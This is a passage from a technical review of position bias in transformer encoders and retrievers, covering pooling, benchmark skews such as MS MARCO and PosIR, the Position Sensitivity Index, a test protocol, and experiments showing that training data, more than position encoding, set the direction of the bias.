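Wu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks, with and without a causal mask, on data where the matching item was always first or last. With sinusoidal or rotary encoding, the networks learned to favour both ends, whether or not they had a mask. With a causal mask but no position encoding, they learned to favour only the beginning. When the matching item was always at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, networks with a position encoding learned whichever preference the data contained. The networks were tiny and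 read only eight items, but the result agrees with the opposite biases that Yu and colleagues produced in BERT. Without a causal mask, the training data seem to determine the direction of the bias.

### Pooling from the front of the text

An encoder can still have a built-in preference for certain positions if it takes the document vector from a token at the front. Ke and colleagues raised this concern about [CLS], but whether it applies before training depends on the kind of attention.

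With an ALiBi penalty of 1/256 per token and otherwise equal scores, [CLS] gives a word 10 tokens away about 6.8 times as much weight as a word 500 tokens away. This preference exists at initialization, although training can counteract it.

Local attention has a similar effect. In ModernBERT's local layers, [CLS] can attend only to itself and the next 64 tokens. If a 1,000-token text passes through one such layer and one layer with full attention, again with uniform attention and λ = ½, a quarter of the weight in the final [CLS] vector comes from the first 65 tokens through the local layer, half is spread almost evenly over the whole text, and the last quarter stays on [CLS]. Each opening token therefore has about nine times the weight of a later one. Averaging all the token vectors would remove most of this difference, because every part of the text would contribute through its own neighbourhood.

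The case is weaker for rotary encoding. In *LMK > CLS*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that rotation makes attention scores shrink with distance, so that [CLS] inherently favours early text. But Chowdhury points out that rotation has no such effect on random vectors. They point in every direction equally often, so rotating them doesn't change the distribution of their dot products. Attention falls off with distance only after training has produced queries and keys that match better when they are close together.

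The original BERT has full attention in every layer and no fixed penalty for distance. Its position vectors are random before training, so no region of the text starts with a systematic advantage. If its [CLS] token tends to attend to the beginning of a text, it must have learned to do so in training.

Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT, a multilingual version of ModernBERT, and measured its last layer's attention on documents of more than 8,192 tokens. Attention from [CLS] concentrated on early tokens. Fine-tuning on longer texts reduced this concentration without removing it.

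They also fine-tuned ModernBERT on the same short passages with different pooling methods. On LongEmbed, a benchmark of long documents, it scored 43.3 with [CLS] pooling and 62.7 with the average of all token vectors. Because the encoder and the data were the same, pooling must have caused the gap. But the scores are not broken down by where the evidence occurs, so some of the gap may come from a general difficulty with long inputs rather than position bias. With mmBERT, averaging did worse than [CLS] on another long-document benchmark, scoring 17.0 against 24.9.

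### Early articles in long-document embeddings

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues tested position bias in encoders more directly in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*. They joined sets of three to six Wikipedia articles, each 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, into documents of at most 8,192 tokens, with one document for every possible order of the articles in a set. Each article appears equally often in each position, so differences in content cannot explain a preference for one position.

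They embedded every document, embedded each article on its own, and computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If an encoder has no position bias, an article's average similarity to the document should be the same wherever it occurs. They tested two encoders that use rotary encoding. mGTE takes the document vector from a start token, `<s>`, which plays the role of [CLS], and jina-v3 averages the token vectors. With three articles per document, the average similarities were:

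| Encoder and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The first article is always the best represented. Neither encoder has learned absolute position vectors, so the bias doesn't depend on them.

The result for jina-v3 also shows that averaging the token vectors doesn't guarantee every position equal influence. As *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) notes, each of these vectors already contains information from the whole document. If tokens everywhere attend strongly to the opening, the average counts the opening many times. In the simplest case, if each of four tokens gives 0.4 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to each of the others, the average of their new vectors also gives 0.4 of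 the weight to the first token.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found signs of such mixing. They averaged jina-v3's token vectors over a single article within the document and compared the result with the vector of the same article encoded on its own. The first article's vector changed least, and the vectors of later articles changed more.

To explain the bias in mGTE, they measured how `<s>` distributes its attention in the last six layers. They divided each document into blocks of 128 tokens, and the first block received the most attention. Smaller rises in attention later in the text also matched some of the similarity profiles. The agreement was only partial, and they conclude that this attention partly explains the bias.

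### Attention as a result of training

The paper's abstract goes further and states that the bias "stems from" front-loaded attention. But this attention was measured in a trained model. If early text was more useful in training, gradient descent would have increased the attention from `<s>` to that text, and the attention pattern would be how the model implements a bias learned from data. The internal differences that Ko and colleagues found in their biased BERT also came from training, since the architecture was unchanged.

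When Schuhmacher and colleagues spread attention more evenly at inference time, the bias decreased. This is evidence that attention transmits the bias, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or the training data made the attention uneven.

The differences between languages favour training over architecture as the explanation for the bias. In mGTE, moving an article from first to second place lowers its similarity by 0.05 in English and by 0.51 in German. Both languages have the same layers, position encoding, pooling and range of article lengths, so a purely architectural bias should be about equally strong in each. Cosine similarities in the two languages may be on slightly different scales, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain that way. In documents with an Italian article followed by three English ones, all four were represented about equally well, so a preference for English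 can cancel the advantage of coming first.

The shape of the bias also does not fit well with attention that simply fades with distance from `<s>`. With six German articles, mGTE's similarity dropped from 0.66 for the first article to 0.44 for the second, then rose to 0.61 for the fifth. If attention faded steadily, the fifth article would be represented less well than the second.

The text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has a causal mask, which should make it especially prone to favouring early words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that neither relative position encoding nor average pooling removed this bias, but leaving summary captions out of the training data did.

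A direct test would run the permutation experiment on the same encoder with random weights, after pre-training, and after fine-tuning on evenly spread evidence. A bias that comes from the architecture should appear with random weights and be hard to remove by fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues provide partial evidence on fine-tuning, since their BERT retriever had almost no slope after training on evenly spread evidence. The mild preference for openings that they found before fine-tuning could come from the architecture or from pre-training on ordinary texts, which often put important information first.

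## How to test for positional shortcuts, and why ordinary benchmarks miss them

On standard benchmarks for long documents, a model that reads only the opening of each document does almost as well as one that reads everything. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 transformer models, mostly rerankers, that rank documents by their relevance to a query. They compared each model with its FirstP baseline, the same model given only the first 512 tokens of each document. On three widely used test collections, MS MARCO, TREC DL and Robust04, no model beat its baseline by more than 5% on average.

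An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), reports results for each model. PARADE Attention, which runs BERT on overlapping chunks of a document and combines their [CLS] vectors, gained the most, at 5.0%, and took 2.5 times as long as its baseline. Longformer gained 3.6% from the text past the cutoff. Big-Bird, another encoder for long inputs, did 7.3% worse with the extra text.

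Either these models can't use late text, or late text rarely matters in these collections. To find out, Boytsov and colleagues located the relevant passages inside MS MARCO documents. About 86% of them start in the first 477 tokens and another 9% in the next 477, although the average document has about 1,400 tokens. They could match only 85% of the passages to their documents, because some web pages had changed between the two rounds of collection. But the share starting in the first 477 tokens was nearly the same, 84%, in a smaller set where people had marked the relevant passages by hand. The 2025 version of their paper found that relevant passages were skewed toward the start of documents in all four long-document corpora it examined, and in six collections from BEIR, a retrieval benchmark that researchers usually treat as a short-document test.

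A skew like this can put a biased model ahead of an unbiased one. Suppose ranker A scores 0.80 wherever the evidence is, while ranker B scores 0.90 on early evidence and 0.20 on late evidence. If 86% of the evidence is early, B's overall score is

0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.20 ≈ 0.80

and the benchmark can't tell the two apart. If half of the evidence were late, B would score 0.55.

### Evidence beyond the first 512 tokens

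Boytsov and colleagues then built a collection, MS MARCO FarRelevant, in which the relevant passage never starts in the first 512 tokens. They joined random irrelevant passages until the text exceeded 512 tokens, then added the relevant passage and more irrelevant ones in random order, up to a total of 1,431 tokens.

Each model's score was its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right document. Ranking 100 candidates at random gives an expected score of about 0.052.

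| Ranker | Trained on MS MARCO only | Then fine-tuned on FarRelevant |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens only | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| BERT on separate chunks, highest score counts | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Longformer, whole document | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC, whole document | 0.120 | 0.397 |
| PARADE with a small transformer on top | 0.243 | 0.419 |

Models that differed by a few percent on the standard collections now differ by a factor of two or more. The truncated BERT does worse than random order, probably because the openings of some wrong documents resemble the query while the opening of the right one never contains the answer. The version that scores chunks separately does well without fine-tuning. It restarts the position numbering at each chunk, so BERT gets no information about where in the document the chunk came from.

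The second column shows that long-input models can use late text. MOSAIC's score more than tripled after training on 50,000 queries with late evidence. This fits the data view that MOSAIC failed earlier because it had learned from MS MARCO that late text seldom matters.

Learned position vectors don't explain the failures either. Longformer has them, yet without fine-tuning it did better than two encoders with ALiBi, MOSAIC (0.120) and JINA (0.069), and a small decoder with rotary encoding (0.078). These models also differ in pre-training and attention, so the comparison isn't evidence that learned vectors protect against the bias.

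FarRelevant changes the kind of text as well as the position of the answer. Its documents are collages of unrelated passages, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text. The fine-tuned scores also don't prove that a model treats all positions alike. No answer starts in the first 512 tokens, so a model can improve by learning to ignore the start of each document, which would be a new positional shortcut in the opposite direction.

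The 2025 version adds RankGPT, which uses large language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rank the documents. RankGPT also performed at the level of random order. Boytsov and colleagues also tried to remove the skew from the training data, with limited success.

### When early placement is real information

News articles usually put the main facts at the top, so some of the skew in these collections reflects how people write. Some may also come from how the collections were made. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021), Hofstätter and colleagues matched answers to their passages in MS MARCO and found that the answers cluster near the beginning, even in short passages. They suggest that the selection of passages may have favoured those with early answers. A model trained on MS MARCO can learn this skew, which need not hold for other documents.

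Even when answers really are concentrated in one part of a document, a model should treat position only as a prior that the content can override. If 86% of answers are in the first part, the odds are about 6 to 1 that a new answer is there too. If the wording alone favours a later passage over the best early candidate by 100 to 1, the combined odds are about 16 to 1 for the later passage. Position changes such a model's choice only when the wording is inconclusive, whereas a positional shortcut also makes a model miss clear matches.

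In document ranking, position can help a model find the answer, but it shouldn't affect the document's score once the model has found it. A contract that answers the query on page 40 is just as relevant as one that answers it on page 1. Position can also be informative in one respect and arbitrary in another within the same document. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* gives the example of newspaper pages that join unrelated articles in no meaningful order. The first paragraph of each article may deserve extra weight, but an article doesn't deserve more weight because it comes first on the page.

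Image classification offers a clean demonstration that datasets differ in how much position helps. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, studied networks that cut an image into patches and add a position vector to each. They estimated how much of the output is due to the position vectors (φₚ) and how much to the image (φᵢ), and defined

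Position-SHAP = φₚ / (φₚ + φᵢ)

Heavy use of position is a fault only if the task doesn't call for it. For satellite images, where a river or a highway can be anywhere in the frame, models were more accurate without position vectors. For photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read only the middle digit, they were much less accurate without them. The effect for ordinary photographs was in between, since photographers tend to centre their subject.

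The same measure would be harder to interpret for text. Bruintjes and van Gemert estimate φₚ by shuffling the position vectors among the patches. Doing this to a sentence would also destroy its word order, which most language tasks need.

### What each test changes

Tests for position bias in text change one aspect of position and keep as much else as possible the same.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
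|---|---|---|
| Shift the indices | The position numbers of the tokens | Words, order and length |
| Move the evidence | The place of one passage | Words, length and query |
| Permute the segments | The order of whole sections | Words and length |
| Compare segment and document vectors | Nothing in the document | The model and the text |
| Trace gradients | Nothing in the document | The model and the text |

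### Shifting the indices

A phase shift tests the stored position vectors directly by renumbering the tokens. The tester runs the same text at several starting positions, leaves [CLS] in its usual place and counts how many predictions change. Sinha and colleagues explain why putting real text in front of a sentence isn't a substitute. "Smoking kills" should mean the same after "Kim said" as after a twelve-word lead-in, but the longer lead-in also gives the model different context.

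A changed prediction shows that the model depends on the vectors of particular positions, but either distortion or undertraining could explain it. Comparing the model's performance on different words at the same shifted position can separate the two. Undertraining is more likely if the model does about equally badly on all words there, and distortion is more likely if it does worse mostly on words that never appeared there in training.

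The shift misses any bias that depends on order within the text, because the first sentence is still first at every starting position. It also can't test relative encodings, as Sinha and colleagues note, since models with these encodings compute distances afresh for each input. If every token, including [CLS], moves by the same amount, the output of such a model should stay the same, so the shift can still be used to check the code for errors.

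### Moving the evidence

To measure how much a position bias hurts performance in practice, the tester moves the passage that justifies the answer to several places in the same document. *Dwell in the Beginning* tested retrievers this way, as did Fayyaz and colleagues. For tagging tasks, swapping two sentences is enough. In the example of the surname Bitar, testing the two sentences in both orders would have kept the words and the length fixed.

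Moving a passage can damage the text. For example, a sentence that begins with "It" can lose its meaning when separated from the sentence that names what "It" refers to. A good control is to move an irrelevant passage of the same length over the same distance, because any drop in performance then comes from the disruption. Truncation can also remove evidence that has been moved past the model's input limit.

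Adding or deleting text is a less reliable test for position bias than moving it. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* reports that adding irrelevant text at the start of a document, or removing text there, lowered the similarity between the old and new embeddings by up to 12.3% more than the same kind of change at the end. But inserting text at the start also moves every later token to a higher position, while inserting it at the end moves none. In an encoder with learned position vectors, the test therefore changes the document's content and also the position vectors added to its later tokens. Replacing a passage with another of equal length would avoid this shift.

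Moving the evidence measures the combined effect of all four explanations, so it can't show by itself which one is right. If the model does worse on early evidence, though, undertrained vectors for late positions can't be the cause, which narrows the choice. Repeating the test on versions of the model trained with the evidence in different places, as Yu and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the training data.

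### Permuting segments

Permutation extends the same idea to every part of a document. Schuhmacher and colleagues, who joined Wikipedia articles in every possible order, fitted a regression to the similarities they measured between each article and its document:

similarity = β₀ + βₚ + error

Here β₀ is the average similarity between the document's vector and the vector of the first article, and βₚ is how much that average changes for the article in place p. Without position bias, every βₚ is zero.

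The method requires documents whose parts make sense in any order. It works for newspaper pages and collections of articles, but shuffling the sections of a legal argument would change its meaning.

Using every order of the articles also leaves less variety in content than the number of documents suggests, because three articles have 6 orders and five have 120. For each language, Schuhmacher and colleagues used 1,002 documents with three articles, which cover 167 different sets of articles, and 1,080 with five, which cover only nine. They allowed for correlated errors within each set, but nine sets are few for that correction to work well. Using only rotations would allow more sets. Five articles have five rotations, which together put every article in every place once, so 1,080 documents could cover 216 sets.

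### Comparing a segment with the whole document

The similarity used in that regression, between a segment's vector and the whole document's, can also be used alone as a test. In an ordinary document, the opening may legitimately score high because openings often summarise what follows. Combining the comparison with permutation removes this confound.

Learned position vectors give a document's first segment another advantage. A segment on its own occupies the first positions in the input, so only the first segment matches its standalone version in position as well as content. Giving each standalone segment the position numbers it has in the document would remove this advantage.

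Because this comparison needs no labels, researchers can run it on an encoder before training and at any stage during it to find out when the bias appears. But the comparison doesn't measure accuracy. A late article may be less similar to the document's vector than an early one and still be similar enough for a search to find the document.

### Tracing gradients

Gradients show how sensitive a model's output is to each token. If s(q, d) is the similarity between a query and a document, the sensitivity to token i is the length of the gradient with respect to that token's input vector:

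gᵢ = ‖∂s(q, d) / ∂wᵢ‖

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed this in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* for two dense retrievers with opposite biases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B does best when the evidence is early, and NV-Embed-v2 does best when it is late. They used 3,131 query-document pairs. Each document was at least 1,024 tokens long and had its evidence near the middle, so both curves should have peaked there if sensitivity followed the evidence.

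Neither curve did. Qwen3's gradient was extremely high at the very beginning, fell sharply, and rose again at the last position. NV-Embed-v2's gradient was low over the first fifth of the document and climbed from the midpoint to the end.

The two curves match the two biases, but Zeng and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the token. The curve for Qwen3 also resembles the U-shape that Chowdhury found in a related decoder with random weights, so part of it may have been there before the model learned anything about retrieval. Comparing gradients before and after training would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data.

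### The Position Sensitivity Index

The Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), computed from the results of such tests, is one minus the ratio of a model's lowest score to its highest. Suppose a retriever scores 0.60 when the evidence is at the beginning, 0.50 when it is in the middle and 0.45 when it is at the end. Its PSI is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25, so its score is 25% lower at its worst position than at its best.

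The index doesn't show the direction of the bias. The same three scores in reverse order also give 0.25, although the model would then favour endings. The individual scores are worth reporting along with the average because they show the direction and whether the bias affects one position or many.

### PosIR and the effect of length

Zeng introduced the index in 2025, in an earlier study that grouped SQuAD questions by where their answers start in the passage. The later the answer came, the less accurate the retrievers were. But SQuAD passages average only 117 words, and studies of longer texts had not varied the position of the evidence while keeping length fixed.

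PosIR, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2026, controls for length. It has 310 datasets covering 31 subject areas in 10 languages. A language model wrote queries about randomly chosen parts of real documents and marked the passage that answers each one. Two rerankers and a language model then scored every document with and without that passage, and Zeng and colleagues kept a query only if removing the passage lowered all three scores. The answering passages are spread broadly over the documents, unlike in MS MARCO, where they tend to come early.

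They sorted the queries into four groups by document length and, within each group, into 20 bins by the relative position of the evidence. The table gives results for five of the ten retrievers they tested, on the groups with the shortest and longest documents.

| Retriever | nDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | nDCG@10, about 1,500–2,000 | PSI, up to 512 tokens | PSI, about 1,500–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
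| mGTE | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| bge-m3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Longer documents lower the average score and make scores depend more on position. These effects are distinct, since on the longest documents Qwen3 and the Llama-based model have nearly the same average score, but Qwen3 is considerably more sensitive to position.

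Small PSI values may not reflect bias, because random variation alone makes the lowest of 20 scores lower than the highest. If the queries are spread evenly, each bin in a length group has roughly 500 per language. With a standard deviation of 0.4 per query and an average score of 0.65, an unbiased retriever would have a PSI of about 0.1. Several values for short documents are barely above that.

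PosIR also compares different queries at different positions, since it doesn't move the evidence. A query about the opening of a web page is often about the page's main topic, which makes it easier to match with a vector for the whole page. This could make an unbiased retriever appear to favour openings. However, NV-Embed-v2 favours endings on the same queries, so the queries can't be the whole explanation. Differences between models on PosIR are therefore better evidence of position bias than any one model's curve.

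Ordinary benchmarks predict results on long documents poorly. Zeng and colleagues compared how the ten retrievers ranked on PosIR and on MMTEB, a standard multilingual benchmark. The correlation between the rankings was 0.73 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.39 for the longest group. With only ten models, both figures are uncertain. For example, KaLM-Embedding-12B had the highest MMTEB score of the ten but the second-lowest score on the longest documents.

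Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between PSI and the type of attention, the pooling method or the size of the model, and suggest that training data may matter more. Size does seem to help within a family. On the longest documents, the PSI of the Qwen3 retrievers falls from 0.49 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.44 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 8 billion. Short training inputs don't determine the direction of the bias, since NV-Embed-v2 and KaLM-Embedding-12B were both trained mainly on short inputs but only NV-Embed-v2 favours endings.

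### Retrievers and rerankers

Zeng's 2025 study also indicated that rerankers are less sensitive to position than dense retrievers. A dense retriever compresses a document into one vector before it receives any query, so whatever the vector leaves out is lost. A reranker reads the query and the document together, so its attention can link query words to matching words anywhere in the text.

This advantage has limits. Nearly all the models that Boytsov and colleagues tested on FarRelevant were rerankers, and several did little better than random order when the evidence came late. They could in principle compare the query with every part of the document, but they didn't do so reliably after training on MS MARCO. A reranker that treats all positions alike in 117-word passages may still fail on evidence 1,000 tokens into a document.

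### A protocol for testing an encoder

1. Run the benchmark with every document cut to its first 512 tokens. If the score hardly falls, the benchmark can't show whether the encoder uses late text.
2. Collect a few hundred documents in which one self-contained passage justifies the answer. Check that each document fits the encoder's limit after tokenization, together with the query if the encoder reads both.
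3. Put the passage at ten evenly spaced places in its document, including the very beginning and the very end, and record the score at each. As a control, leave the evidence in place and move an irrelevant passage of equal length. Repeat this with documents of two or three different lengths.
4. Report the score at every position, the average and the PSI. To find out how large a PSI chance alone would produce, shuffle the position labels within each document many times and recompute it.
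5. If the bias exceeds that level, look for its source. Count where the evidence occurs in the fine-tuning data, and compare segment and document vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the encoder has learned position vectors, run a phase shift as well.
6. Check where the evidence occurs in the documents that the encoder will process in use. A preference for openings may do little harm in a news archive, but it is a serious fault in a search over contracts that put their definitions in an appendix.

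## What moves the bias: a different encoding or different training data

If learned position vectors cause position bias, an encoder with another position encoding should have less of it. If the training data cause it, moving the evidence in the training data should move the bias. In experiments, changing the encoding had small and inconsistent effects, while changing the data reversed the direction of the bias.

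### Ten copies of the same sentence

Ben Amor and colleagues, who found the Bitar error, compared encodings by testing models on repeated sentences. They fine-tuned each model to find names, leaving out the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of the texts. At test time they gave it the same sentence up to ten times in a row, with a [SEP] token between copies, and scored each copy separately. If the sentence has ten tokens, the first copy takes up positions 1 to 10 and the tenth 100 to 109. The copies add no new words that could cause errors, as the surrounding words may have done with Bitar.

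The table gives F1 on CoNLL03. "One copy" is the ordinary test.

| Model | Position encoding | One copy | Fifth copy | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Learned absolute | 90.66 | 89.04 | 88.35 |
| ERNIE | Learned absolute | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| ELECTRA | Learned absolute | 91.0 | 84.9 | 83.91 |
| BERT variant | Relative, in the key | 90.47 | 85.77 | 85.53 |
| BERT variant | Relative, in key and query | 90.32 | 85.25 | 85.04 |
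| RoFormer | Rotary | 85.34 | 82.7 | 81.38 |
| BLOOM (decoder) | ALiBi | 75.15 | 70.87 | 68.8 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | Learned absolute | 79.16 | 57.3 | 43.3 |

Learned absolute vectors do not appear to be the main cause of the bias, because BERT, which uses them, loses the least of any model in the table. It loses 2.3 points by the tenth copy, while the rotary model loses 4 and the relative variants lose about 5. The order is the same on OntoNotes, a larger collection, where BERT loses 2.1 points, the rotary model 3.5 and the relative variants 5.0 and 5.5.

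Encoders with the same kind of position vectors also differ a lot. ELECTRA loses 7.1 points, three times as much as BERT. Short pre-training inputs can't explain the difference, because most of BERT's inputs were shorter than ELECTRA's.

But the models also had different pre-training, and RoFormer is already five points behind BERT on single sentences, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. GPT-2's score for the tenth copy also had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs.

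The test also changes the input's length and repetitiveness along with position. A single copy is a short input, while the tenth copy comes at the end of an input ten times as long, with repeated text and [SEP] tokens. The relative variants lose nearly 5 points by the fifth copy and only 0.2 more by the tenth. If distance from the start mattered most to them, the loss should keep growing, so it looks more like an effect of the longer, repetitive input. A cleaner test would compare the tenth copy with the first copy of the same input.

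Skewed labels within the training sentences don't fully explain the losses either. In TweeBank, a set of tweets labelled with parts of speech, the four most common tags occur fairly evenly over the first 25 words. BERT's score still dropped from 78.6 to 74.4 by the tenth copy, and the relative and rotary models lost between 4 and 5 points. But few of the tweets have more than 25 words, so the late copies fall at positions where the models saw hardly any labels in training. The losses are therefore consistent with both a lack of supervision at late positions and a general difficulty with long inputs.

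Document embedding models also show the bias with different encodings. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in models with learned absolute, ALiBi and rotary encodings. Public models like these usually differ in their training data as well as their encoding, so comparing them can't show how much the encoding contributes. Wu and Albreiki, in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, studied models that match images with text and found that their text encoders favour the beginning of the text. They attribute this to several causes, including the position encoding and the training loss.

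### Different encodings from one BERT checkpoint

Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They replaced the position vectors of one pre-trained BERT with another encoding and continued pre-training on books and Wikipedia, first with 128-token inputs and then with 512-token inputs. They gave a BERT with its original vectors the same extra training. Then they fine-tuned every version on GLUE and on two versions of SQuAD, the second of which has some questions that the passage doesn't answer.

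| Position encoding | GLUE average | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 36.47 | 50.48 |
| Learned absolute | 82.2 | 89.44 | 76.43 |
| Fixed sinusoidal, absolute | 80.5 | 89.45 | 76.12 |
| Learned relative | 81.7 | 90.50 | 79.85 |
| Relative, sinusoidal with learned frequencies | 82.2 | 90.45 | 79.40 |

Learned absolute vectors do as well as any single encoding on GLUE, which is mostly classification tasks. Relative encodings do better on SQuAD, where the model has to mark the exact words of the answer. They lead by about one point on the first version of SQuAD and three on the second.

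To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues gave each model inputs made of a single repeated word, so that only position could affect attention. They averaged the first layer's attention over 300 such words and measured how much it varied among pairs of tokens the same distance apart. A score of 0 means attention depends on distance alone. BERT's learned vectors scored 0.503 with [CLS] and [SEP] included and 0.014 without them. Learned relative vectors scored 0.118 with them and 0.001 without.

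After pre-training, BERT's position vectors work almost like a relative encoding for ordinary words, at least in the first layer. The main exceptions are the special tokens. Wang and colleagues think the flexibility to treat these tokens differently helps on GLUE, because classification uses the vector of [CLS], which always comes first. Marking an answer in SQuAD doesn't depend on [CLS] in the same way and benefits more from treating equal distances between words the same.

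Relative encodings raised SQuAD scores, but the scores don't show where in the passage the extra correct answers were, so the result isn't good evidence that these encodings reduce position bias. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, a BERT trained on all of SQuAD was already about equally good at answers in the first sentence and later ones. Since there was little bias to remove, the improvement probably came from marking answers more precisely throughout the passage.

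### Moving the evidence in the training data

Yu and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took English Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters and cut each one into three equal parts. For each part, a language model wrote a question that only that part should answer. Three rerankers then scored the question against each part separately. Yu and colleagues kept a question only if all three rerankers scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than both other parts.

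About 481,000 of 2.9 million questions passed. As a check, a language model read the three parts one at a time, without being told which was intended. For 90.4% of the questions that passed, it found the answer only in the intended part.

The researchers had asked for questions about all three parts, but 70% of those that passed were about beginnings. Automatically generated training data can therefore favour beginnings without anyone intending it. Yu and colleagues corrected this by sampling four training sets of about 41,000 questions each, with the evidence always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or in each part equally often. All four had the same mixture of document lengths.

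They fine-tuned eight models on each of the four training sets, for 32 runs in total. For each model, only the training set changed between runs. Every batch contained documents of similar length, so the model couldn't use length to tell the right document from the wrong ones.

The main test was SQuAD-PosQ, which sorts questions into six bins by the character position where the answer starts. The table gives the PSI, which is higher when a retriever's score depends more on where the evidence is.

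| Model | Position encoding | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Learned absolute | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer | Learned absolute | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | Rotary | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | Rotary | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium (decoder) | Learned absolute | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
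| BLOOM-560M (decoder) | ALiBi | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE (decoder) | None | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (decoder) | Rotary | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

All eight models retrieved best near the position of the evidence in their training data. After training on beginnings, for example, Qwen3 scored 0.672 on answers in the first 100 characters and 0.407 on answers that start after character 500. After training on ends, it scored 0.415 and 0.702, respectively.

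Balanced training gave every model its lowest PSI, 57% to 87% below that of its worst skewed run. This comparison favours balanced training because it uses the worst of three skewed runs. The runs trained on beginnings are a more realistic baseline, since natural training data tend to favour beginnings. Compared with those runs, balanced training reduced the PSI by 52% to 86%.

Balanced training hardly reduced average accuracy. It produced the highest average nDCG@10 for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best run for each of the other three.

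The position encoding doesn't predict which models pick up the strongest bias. After training on beginnings, BERT and Longformer were the least sensitive to position and GPT-2 was the most sensitive, although all three use learned absolute position embeddings. After training on ends, BERT was the most sensitive and Longformer the least.

TinyLlama-NoPE has no position encoding and gets position information only indirectly, such as through its causal mask. Yet after training on beginnings, it had the second-highest PSI in that column.

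Three models could process the longer documents of FineWeb-PosQ, another test collection. Again compared with the worst skewed run, balanced training lowered the PSI there from 0.476 to 0.108 for ModernBERT-base, from 0.426 to 0.116 for ModernBERT-large, and from 0.359 to 0.116 for Qwen3. On four subject areas of PosIR, the balanced versions had PSIs of 0.158, 0.138 and 0.261. Some sensitivity to position can therefore remain even with rotary encoding and balanced data.

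### Biases that fine-tuning had to overcome

The training data also overrode position biases that the models had before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues deleted one third of a document at a time and measured how much Qwen3's embedding changed. Before fine-tuning, the embedding depended strongly on the end of the document, because Qwen3 takes the document vector from the last token.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Beginning deleted | Middle deleted | End deleted |
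|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| Trained on beginnings | 0.257 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Trained on ends | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.278 |
| Balanced | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

Training on beginnings moved most of the weight to the opening, even though the pooling token stayed at the end of the text. This fits the idea that pooling gives an untrained retriever a starting preference, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that pooling fixes the direction of the bias.

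Fine-tuning didn't remove every earlier preference. In another test, Yu and colleagues moved the evidence to ten places in MS MARCO documents and measured the similarity between query and document. For GPT-2, similarity was highest with the evidence at the very end, even after training on data with the evidence at the beginning or in the middle. Its rankings on SQuAD-PosQ still followed the training data, so the two tests gave different results for this model. One possible reason is that ranking involves comparing several documents, while the similarity test scores each document on its own.

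### Position or type of content

One objection to all of these results is that questions about the beginning of an article may differ from questions about its end. A Wikipedia article often begins by defining its subject and may end with the subject's later history. A retriever trained on beginnings may therefore have learned to favor definitions, wherever they occur, rather than the opening itself.

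Yu and colleagues tested this by rearranging documents. For each of 15,000 questions held out from training, they placed the third of the document that contains the answer at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. They kept the other two thirds in the document and didn't change the question. They then averaged the scores for each combination of the third's original and new positions, which gave nine averages.

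If mᵣₚ is the average score for evidence that came from part r and now stands at place p, mₚ the average over all r, and m the average of the whole grid, then the share of the variation due to the new place is

share = 3·Σₚ(mₚ − m)² / ΣᵣΣₚ(mᵣₚ − m)²

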